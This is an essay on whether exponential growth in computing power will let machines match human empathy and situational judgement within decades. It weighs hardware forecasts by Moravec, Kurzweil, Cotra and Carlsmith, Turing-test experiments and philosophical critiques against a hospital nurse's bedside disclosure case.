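# Does growing computing power mean machines will match human empathy and situational judgement within decades?

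## The argument from computing power and the skills it concerns

The argument from computing power holds that, because the amount of calculation computers can perform is growing exponentially, machines will equal human beings within decades, in social skills as well as in logic and arithmetic. Its best-known proponents are the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Kurzweil's "human levels" of capability included "understanding and responding appropriately to emotion" from the start. He later told Brian O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that emotional intelligence was where people still had an edge over computers, and that he expected a working artificial brain in 2029.

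A machine that matched people at empathy and situational judgement would have to respond as well as a nurse does in cases like this one on a hospital ward. A 58-year-old man had a scan in the afternoon, and the report on his chart describes a mass on the pancreas that is probably cancer. The consultant will talk to him at nine the next morning. At 2 a.m. the patient is awake and frightened, and he asks the nurse, who has read the report, whether the scan found anything. She has to decide how much to tell him.

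### Compute, in training and in use

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: one FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations a chip performs each second.)

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in this process, which the developer carries out once per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, lists Grok 4, from Elon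 Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). A person doing one operation a second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to finish.

Inference compute is the computation a finished model does each time it answers someone. If the man on the ward typed his question into a chatbot, a quick reply would take very little computation. A "reasoning" model takes more because it first writes out intermediate steps, perhaps comparing several possible replies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more data, but recent ones have come increasingly from inference compute and post-training (the further training that follows text prediction).

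### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Compute will keep growing.
2. More compute yields more general ability.
3. That general ability extends to empathy and situational judgement.
4. The rate of improvement is high enough to reach the human level within decades.

The conclusion follows only if all of these hold. If computing power stops growing, progress that depends on that growth stalls at whatever level it has reached. If more computing power does not improve ability, a faster computer only gives the frightened man the same clumsy answer sooner. If ability does not carry over to social skills, a machine could excel at mathematics and have no bedside manner. And even if its bedside manner improved every year, it could still take three centuries to match the nurse's, or level off before reaching it.

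People who forecast machine intelligence often argue from different premises without noticing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), several technologists said when they expected computers to be as capable as the brain. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, answered "Soon", reasoning that computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thought hardware would roughly match the brain before long, but he said progress in algorithms was harder to predict. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, named caring and empathy among the traits that machines might lack for a long time. All three could be right about hardware and still disagree about whether machines will match a nurse's empathy and judgement.

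The hardware trend is evidence that computing power will keep growing, and even that evidence becomes weak well before "decades". Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips account for the smaller part of this growth. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold growth. *Singularity review repost* (2012), a critical review of Kurzweil, treats Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) as the key to his case. But Kurzweil's own model also has a separate term for rising spending on computation, which now contributes most of the growth.

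Growth in spending is a poor basis for extrapolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. Ten more years of 3.5-fold annual growth would raise that to about $138 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. If budgets stopped rising and only chips improved, at today's pace, compute would grow about 54-fold in a decade, compared with nearly ten-million-fold if the present trend continued.

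Growth in computing power also faces nearer limits. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense and that developers will reach that length around 2027; longer runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018. The leading laboratories have also grown faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out in another analysis that this cannot continue once they hold most of the stock. Rapid growth could still last several more years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers exponential growth in compute technically feasible until around 2030 but much harder to forecast after that.

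There is good evidence that more compute tends to improve general ability. According to Epoch AI, training with more compute and data has consistently led to better performance. But compute is one ingredient among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but which does better on a range of tests. The leading score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. Nobody could have predicted that change of pace from training compute, which had been growing at much the same rate since 2020. Kurzweil himself called the necessary hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and discussed software at length, so it would be unfair to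 attribute to him the claim that computing power alone is enough.

The premise about speed depends on how much the skill improves with added compute, which hardware trends don't show. Suppose (the figures are invented) that skilled nurses average 80 points on some valid measure of bedside judgement, that today's best model gets 60, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold about every 1.4 years. If each tenfold increase adds five points, the model catches up in under six years. If it adds half a point, catching up takes 57 years and 10⁴⁰ times as much compute, which nobody will supply. If scores level off at 75, the model never catches up. Compute grows at the same rate in all three cases, so choosing between them requires measuring how this particular skill responds to compute, and that requires knowing what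 the skill is.

### Empathy and its neighbours

Psychologists still disagree about how to define empathy, according to *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*. *Tool or Companion?*, a paper on the psychological risks of chatbots, uses a common division of empathy into three parts.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks. The nurse exercises it when she realises that the man asking about his scan wants to know whether he will live to see his daughter's wedding. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to what the other person feels, as when her own stomach tightens. *The anatomy of empathy* also requires the observer to know that the feeling started with the other person, which separates empathy from catching a mood. Empathic concern is being moved to help him for his own sake.

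These can occur separately. A confidence trickster may read a person's fear very accurately and not care about the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* describes empathy as often a fairly neutral way of gathering information about what others feel. A new nurse, by contrast, might feel the man's fear so strongly that she finds a reason to leave the room. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard questionnaire described in *AI Empathy as a Human Disposition in Generative AI Interaction*, has separate scales for this "personal distress", perspective taking and empathic concern.

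Definitions of empathy vary. *Impact of Aging on Empathy* classes empathic concern as emotional empathy, and some writers use the word "empathy" only for the affective part. Medical educators lean towards the cognitive part. The definition for patient care in *Exploration and confirmation of the latent variable structure of the Jefferson scale* is mainly cognitive: understanding the patient's experience, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. A nurse can meet that definition without feeling the patient's distress. Forecasters who use the medical definition are therefore judging machines on a very different task from those who use the affective one, and they may not realise that they have chosen a definition.

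Two related terms can be confused with empathy. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. It overlaps heavily with cognitive empathy, and some psychologists use the terms interchangeably, but it also covers thoughts that involve no feeling, such as the man's mistaken belief that his drip contains chemotherapy. Emotional intelligence, when psychologists test it as an ability, is skill in reasoning with and about emotions. *More than just emotional intelligence online* divides it into perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, including one's own. The nurse uses it to keep her voice level, but she could also use it to sell him something, because the definition doesn't require her to wish him well.

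Wishing the frightened man well also doesn't make the nurse a good judge of what to do. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who sympathised with someone tended to give that person higher priority for medical treatment, against their own principles of fairness. Out of concern, the nurse may sit with the man for an hour while somebody in the next bay waits for pain relief.

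### Situational judgement, and what anyone can check

Situational judgement is recognising what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. *A New Layered Model on Emotional Intelligence* quotes Aristotle's remark that anyone can get angry, but getting angry with the right person, at the right time and to the right degree is hard. Telling the truth also takes this kind of judgement, because hearing that the scan showed something and that the doctor will explain it at nine will help one patient sleep better and keep another awake.

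The nurse's task is a mixture of things that someone could check afterwards and things that nobody could, or not fully.

| What she has to get right | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| What the scan report means | Against the chart and a textbook |
| Whether hospital rules let a nurse disclose a diagnosis | Against the written policy |
| What the man already suspects, and how frightened he is | By asking him, though he may hide it |
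| Whether he understood what she told him | By having him explain it back |
| Whether to tell him tonight, and how much | No measurement or answer key is enough |

That last entry makes the skill "non-empirical", meaning that measurement or a known answer cannot, on its own, establish whether someone exercised it rightly. Evidence still matters, and a hospital could run a trial in which nurses disclose early to some patients and wait with others, then measure the patients' sleep and anxiety. Someone would still have to decide how much extra sleep justifies a night of not knowing, and whether the average patient in the trial resembles this man, since nobody can test both choices on him. The skill isn't a matter of taste either. Almost anyone would condemn a nurse who told him the scan was clear, or who recited the survival rate for pancreatic cancer and went on with her round.

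The premise that general ability extends to social skills is most open to doubt here. Reasoning systems have made their clearest progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, someone can verify each step. The report states that nobody yet knows how far the gains will generalise to fields that have less training data and where performance is hard to assess. Most entries in the nurse's table can be checked, so a model could get very good at most of her job by the methods that work for mathematics, but the man is asking about the one entry that can't be checked.

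### What it would take to match a person

"Match" can mean three things. A machine might score as well as people on a test, such as choosing the reply that a panel of experienced nurses prefers in a written version of the case. It might get the same results for the people it serves, so that frightened patients who talk to it end up as well informed, as calm and as able to make decisions as those who talk to the nurse. Or it might have the same inner states, with something in it corresponding to the nurse's tightened stomach and her wish for the patient to be all right. People dispute whether genuine empathy requires such states, but affective empathy does, because it is by definition a feeling.

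The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful a system is in practice. For example, a written case states the relevant facts, but a nurse on a ward has to notice for herself that a patient has turned his phone face down and stopped answering his wife.

Whether a machine matches humans also depends on which human is the standard. The average adult has never told a stranger that he may have cancer and would probably do it badly, so a machine could do better than the average adult and still be unfit for a hospital ward. A skilled palliative-care nurse is a much higher standard, but even her performance depends on whether she has a quiet hour to spare or eleven other patients at two in the morning. A forecaster who says machines will equal "humans" should specify which of these standards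 they will meet, and in which of the three senses. Kurzweil's phrase about responding "appropriately" to emotion leaves both open.

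## Forecasts made from hardware curves and how they turned out

### Moravec's estimate

Forecasting machine intelligence from hardware requires an estimate of how much calculation a brain does. Moravec based his on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot-vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching a whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

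Moravec based the date on the falling price of computing. By his account, AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take nearly 18 doublings. Computers had doubled in power every 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, reaching the target would take 18 to 26 years. He expected a machine with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

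Moravec expected machines to gain social skills much later than the hardware. He compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and "social interaction" among the highest peaks. At the 1998 rate, he thought the flood would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. Anyone who cites him as predicting machine empathy in the 2020s is using his date for the hardware.

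His evidence that ability follows hardware was a list of things computers had begun to do once they were fast enough. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could keep a van on a road. Programs that read printed text arrived with 10-MIPS machines at the end of the 1980s, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces came after machines reached 100 MIPS. He attributed AI's slow progress before 1990 to the computers its researchers used. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those used for AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS because the field moved from a few expensive machines to many cheap ones.

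Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But a third or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too, so the comparison does little to confirm his estimate. The amount of calculation needed for championship chess also soon fell. In 2006, better software allowed the program Deep Fritz to beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary PC while examining about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate.

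In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published with Moravec's replies, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because these fields seemed limited by computer speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, progress in the fields they avoided is little evidence of progress on the problems they chose. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both fast computation and "terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he still thought that, under the circumstances of the time, computing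 power determined the rate of progress. The exchange matters for empathy because knowing what to tell a frightened patient looks much more like a problem of knowledge than of speed.

Hanson also argued that if progress depends on computing power per researcher, a funder should sack most of the researchers and buy bigger computers for the rest. In an example Moravec worked through with invented figures, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for full AI in year 20, and ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, which implies that a shortage of ideas, as well as of hardware, limits progress.

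In the same commentary, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain, because it is a thin, highly specialised sheet and the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too low, though a smaller ratio makes it too high. By counting signals between groups of neurons, he estimated 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's total. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical but defended volume as the better measure, because one neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of fifty small ones. If computers doubled in power annually, a hundredfold error would delay the forecast by less than seven years.

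Włodzisław Duch, a neural network researcher, objected to the emphasis on speed. An earlier AI programme, the "fifth generation" project, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and little had come of it. Duch wrote that speed was "just one necessary condition" and that a machine also needed the right structure. Moravec answered that a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, and that computers had been short of human brainpower by a factor of a hundred million. His comparison is a good reason to think the early machines had too little computing power, but it doesn't show what else a machine would need.

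### Kurzweil's curve and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil counted connections instead of comparing volumes. He took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, allowed 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He could afford the higher target because his curve was steeper. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time was itself shrinking, from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001. The formula he fitted was:

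calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The year appears in an exponent within an exponent, so the growth rate itself increases over time. For 2023 the formula gives about 10¹⁶, within a factor of two of his figure for one brain. For 2049 it gives about 10²⁶, enough for ten billion brains. He thought that even if his brain estimate were off by several powers of ten, these dates would shift by relatively few years.

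Kurzweil's preferred way to create the software was to copy the brain. He expected robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030 and to scan the brain from inside, connection by connection. He also expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century, after which they could read all the world's literature.

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges question people and machines by text and try to tell which is which. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity.

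Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people talk from experiences a computer can't have, because they live in bodies and physical surroundings, and their feelings shape what they can think. He thought a smart judge could expose a machine by asking about such experiences. He also argued that a machine couldn't pick up the missing knowledge by reading, because most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down or could fully put it into words. In his view, a computer that had scanned a whole library would therefore come across as an idiot savant.

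In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil accepted much of Kapor's argument. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, and called perceiving and responding to it "the most complex thing that we do". But he saw no reason why engineers couldn't work out how the brain does it, and he expected machines to have real or virtual bodies. He said the bet concerned performance, not awareness, and that a machine could model itself and other people whether or not it was conscious. He thought Kapor's best argument was that people learn mostly from experience, and answered that machines would learn from dealing with people and from watching human interaction on the web. A machine would also have to defend an invented life story for hours, which he thought would take greater than human intelligence.

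The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published, are demanding. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. The computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- finish level with or above at least two of the three real people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem, comparing median ranks.

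Everyone may lie about their history. A committee with one member for each side and a third between them chooses the judges and fixes the details. Each session includes at least three trials, and Kurzweil can call for an early session if he or someone else pays for it. Even a perfect imitator could fail through bad luck, because the second condition requires it to do at least as well as most of the real people.

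The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is still open. In 2014 Kurzweil rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test, and he predicted a long run of dubious claims. Barnett (2020) opened a question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. At one reading, the forecast probability was 85%, which gives Kapor much worse odds than he would have had a decade ago. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), has shown an estimate of May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to 2033.

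### What the Turing test experiments found

Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure was not his pass mark. His criterion was whether questioners would be wrong as often as in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent Turing test experiments. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a public online version in which each judge talked to a single partner. With the best instructions they found, GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports rates of 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people in five-minute conversations. ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s,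 scored 22% in both experiments.

In the harder three-party version of the Turing test, the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and has to choose which is the person. A machine picked 50% of the time is one that judges can't tell from a person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that three current systems reached at least 50% with suitable prompts. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that in five-minute tests with 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. In a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time and LLaMa again 56% of the time.

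The researchers had told these models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. When the researchers told them only that this was a Turing test, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. Working that out is a large part of situational judgement, and the researchers had done it for the models by giving them a persona.

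The judges were also fairly easy to convince. Most made small talk, asking about the other's day, opinions and feelings, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. In the five-minute games, almost a quarter of the judges who met ELIZA chose it over a real person. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-5, found that statistical models could predict judges' choices from differences in linguistic features alone. The games tested the skill of sounding like an ordinary stranger online, which nobody needs at a patient's bedside.

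Passing these tests would not win the bet, because a judge who divides fifteen minutes between two partners gives each about seven and a half, a sixteenth of the time the bet allows. Over two hours, a judge can return to an earlier story and look for contradictions, or ask the kind of question Kapor had in mind about what a place smelled like. But tripling the length of the chat did not change LLaMa's score, and by late 2026 there are much stronger models than those tested. Kurzweil may well win well before the deadline, but he would need a session under the agreed rules to do so.

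### Checking the hardware dates

By 2018 these forecasts had reached people who run hospitals and law firms. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) said that if Moore's law continued, the average desktop computer would have the processing power of a human brain by 2020 and of all humanity combined by 2050. They were less careful with this projection than with their argument that a machine need not copy an expert's thinking to match the expert (they call the opposite view the "AI fallacy").

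The Susskinds' prediction that a desktop computer would match all of humanity's brains by 2050 doesn't follow from their assumption that processing power doubles every two years. If a desktop equalled one brain in 2020, 15 doublings would bring it to about 33,000 brains by 2050. Equalling eight billion would take 33 doublings, or 66 years, until 2086. The Susskinds added that if the pace halved, our grandchildren's computers would be the ones to outdo humanity, but at that pace the date would be about 2152. Kurzweil also arrived at 2050, but he assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking.

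The Susskinds also gave no figure for the brain's computing power, and forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used. The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared several methods, including adding up the work of neurons and their connections, scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do (as Moravec did), and using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. He considered estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ reasonable, a range that includes Moravec's and Kurzweil's. He added that someone would first have to write the right software, which might be very hard.

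Current prices allow a rough test. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 at $1,599, does about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Its successor, the RTX 5090, released in 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴, or twice that at lower precision. These operations aren't identical to the general-purpose instructions of 1998, because a graphics card is fast only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once, but Moravec's vision programs and today's AI models both work that way.

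| Forecast | Operations a second | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a brain's worth in a home computer | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Met by about 2025, at roughly twice the price he named |
| Kurzweil: a brain's worth in a supercomputer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2010 | Met in 2012, by the peak speed of IBM's Sequoia |
| Kurzweil: a brain's worth for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2023 | Missed by a factor of 200 to 400 |
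| Susskind and Susskind: a brain's worth in an average desktop | not stated | 2020 | Missed; a desktop without a graphics card did around 10¹², below even Carlsmith's low figure |

Kurzweil's forecast was wrong because growth didn't accelerate as he expected. His formula has performance per dollar more than doubling every year in the 2020s, while Epoch AI's measured rate is 49% a year. At that rate, $1,000 will buy the computing power he estimated for a human brain around 2040. Slower growth also makes errors in the brain estimate matter more than he assumed. Carlsmith's reasonable range spans a factor of ten thousand, which computers would take 23 years to cross at 49% a year, compared with about twelve on Kurzweil's curve. Uncertainty about the brain is therefore enough to move a hardware date by a generation, without counting any uncertainty about software.

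### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Later forecasters asked how much it would take to train one, because today's systems use far more computation in training than in answering any one person. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, developed this approach in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She defined TAI (transformative AI) as AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

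The method starts with guesses at the training compute such a system would need using the techniques of 2020. Each guess is based on a quantity from biology, called an "anchor". A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ operations in its first billion seconds, or 32 years, and that is the lifetime anchor. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history might together have done about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of her weight on anchors in between. For these, she assumed a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain, and extrapolated from existing networks to the amount of training data it would need. She then projected trends in the cost of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness to spend, to work out when developers could afford the compute for each anchor. Her median date was about 2050.

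Cotra's middle anchors depend on the "horizon length", the amount of experience a system must go through before it gets feedback on how well it did. This matters for social skills because their feedback can be slow. A next-word prediction can be checked almost immediately, but a nurse who tells a patient about his scan might learn only weeks later whether that was kind. Longer horizons multiply the compute a system needs, by up to many thousands of times, so the same method would predict a much later date for a skill with slow feedback than for one with fast feedback.

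Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He read Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as forecasting human-level AI for around 2010, and thought the newer forecast would fail for the same reason that one had. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost useless for estimating how much the other needs. He noted that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would date human-level AI to the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, how much compute AI needs depends on which algorithms people discover, and that can't be inferred from the biological figures.

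Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the anchors, which were better at setting bounds than at picking a year. He argued that if developers can one day afford several of these enormous quantities of training compute, it would be somewhat surprising if they still hadn't built transformative AI. The framework therefore gives reason to expect transformative AI this century, without explaining how it would be built. Karnofsky seems right that this use is more defensible, but it is also much weaker, and people quoted the report mainly for its median.

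The precise dates have held up poorly since then. Leading training runs passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ in 2022, but nobody would have called the resulting systems human-level (Cotra had given that anchor little weight). Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the lifetime anchor. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier, to about 2040. The evolution anchor is seventeen powers of ten above the lifetime anchor, a gap that chips improving at today's pace would take almost a century to close, so a forecast depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives each anchor. Even a correct date for transformative AI might be wrong for the nurse's skills, which Cotra's definition doesn't require.

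### Price, spending and the size of the largest runs

Moore's law is, loosely, about how much computing a dollar buys, and Moravec had that quantity in mind. When one commentator asked why nobody should spend tens of millions on a supercomputer for AI straight away, Moravec answered that computing power grows exponentially with time but only linearly with money, and that he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

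Since then, rising budgets have contributed more than better chips to the growth of training compute. Anyone who cites today's AI models as confirmation of a Moore's law curve is confusing higher spending with better chips, and will be wrong about the future if spending slows.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that by 2030 developers could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is some 400 times larger than Grok 4's. Electricity was the tightest constraint, because a run that size needs several gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. The supply of advanced chips would allow about four times as much compute as the power supply. The stock of training data and the delays in passing information between so many chips would limit training only at still larger scales. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach the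 power limit around 2029, but only if they chose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimate is two years old, and companies have announced a great deal of construction since.

### How the abilities arrived

The forecasters did better on some capabilities than their critics expected. Kurzweil's prediction that computers would read and understand text by about 2020 was only a few years early, if what language models do counts as understanding. His date for the Turing test looks good. But the robots the size of blood cells that he expected to scan brains are not doing so, and no one built a language model by copying a brain. The main route turned out to be having machines read large amounts of text, which he had treated as secondary.

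LLaMa-3.1-405B shows that Moravec overestimated the computing power needed to run a machine that can hold a fifteen-minute conversation and greatly underestimated the computation needed to train one. Meta reports that it trained the model on about 15 trillion word fragments, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and up to 16,000 high-end chips. Moravec's $1,000 home machine would have needed about 12,000 years to do that. He did foresee that factories would train systems on much larger computers and then copy the results into small ones, but he suggested computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful, which would still have taken twelve years. Running the trained model takes roughly 800 billion operations per word fragment, so at ten fragments a second it uses less than a tenth of the computing power Moravec allowed for a brain.

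Hanson's question about knowledge also has a partial answer. The terabytes of training text came from the web, where hundreds of millions of people had written to each other about their days, arguments and illnesses. Faster hardware didn't produce that text, but no one could have trained a model on it without that hardware. Kapor had reasoned that feelings and physical experience wouldn't be found in books. But people had written enough about them for a model, when instructed to do so, to pass as a shy young person for fifteen minutes.

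## Whether empathy and judgement require feeling or a stake in the outcome

A language model can pass as a shy young person without being shy. Several philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists think that empathy and judgement likewise require more than convincing behaviour, and that no amount of compute will supply what is missing. If they are right, the forecasts based on hardware are wrong whatever dates they give. Kapor held a version of this view too, but he bet that a judge could detect the difference in two hours of conversation.

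### Calculation, know-how and commitment

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA to imitate a psychotherapist's first interview with a patient. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), he thought it solved a limited problem, and that a general solution was impossible because everyday talk depends so heavily on context. Many people took ELIZA for the general solution anyway, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby proposed computer psychotherapists. Weizenbaum answered them in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

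*Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, deciding is computation, which someone could eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which takes in things that aren't mathematical, such as emotions. Given a scoring rule, a computer could decide which patient a nurse should see first, but someone has to choose the rule.

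Weizenbaum's main conclusion was moral. He rejected Colby's proposal because he thought it wrong, whether or not it was feasible. University of St Andrews lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason* likewise describe him as attacking some uses of AI, not its possibility. He also believed that a machine's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, but his moral objection doesn't depend on that. A better chatbot therefore wouldn't refute him, because he would still want a machine kept away from the frightened man even if it equalled the nurse on every test.

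In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that machines would fail because intelligence doesn't consist of applying rules to explicit facts. To apply the rule "tell patients the truth unless it would harm them", for example, a nurse has to recognise harm. A rule for recognising harm would need further rules about which signs count when, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a place in a shared way of life, which make some features of a situation stand out as important. With his brother Stuart, he described how people develop a skill, from novices who follow rules to experts who mostly just see what to do. Patricia Benner applied their scheme to nurses in *From Novice to Expert* (1984). A student nurse might look up the disclosure policy, while an experienced nurse would notice from the doorway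 that a patient has been crying.

This criticism has held up well against the programs Dreyfus had in mind, whose programmers wrote the rules by hand. Language models learn from examples instead. Dreyfus considered neural networks in a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), and changed his argument. He argued that a network can generalise from its examples in many different ways, and that it would need human needs and emotions and something like a human body to generalise as people do. That prediction has held up less well. Models without bodies generalise from human text in ways people mostly find sensible, presumably because the people who wrote the text had bodies. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton similarly attributes apparent machine empathy more to collective human intelligence than to artificial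 intelligence. Dreyfus could still be right about situations that people seldom write down, but researchers would have to test models in those situations to find the failures.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith calls what learning systems do "reckoning". He reserves "judgement" for thought that rests on ethical commitment and fits the situation at hand. In his view, a system capable of judgement would have to care whether its description of the world is true, and give up the description when it proves false.

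Suppose the scan report on the man's chart belongs to another patient with the same surname. Software can catch this by comparing dates of birth, if a designer thought to include the check. A nurse who is concerned for the man rather than his record may doubt the record for reasons nobody listed, such as the report mentioning an old gallbladder operation when he has no scar. Smith thought that existing methods, and more powerful versions of them, wouldn't produce this commitment, but he didn't say that no machine could ever have it.

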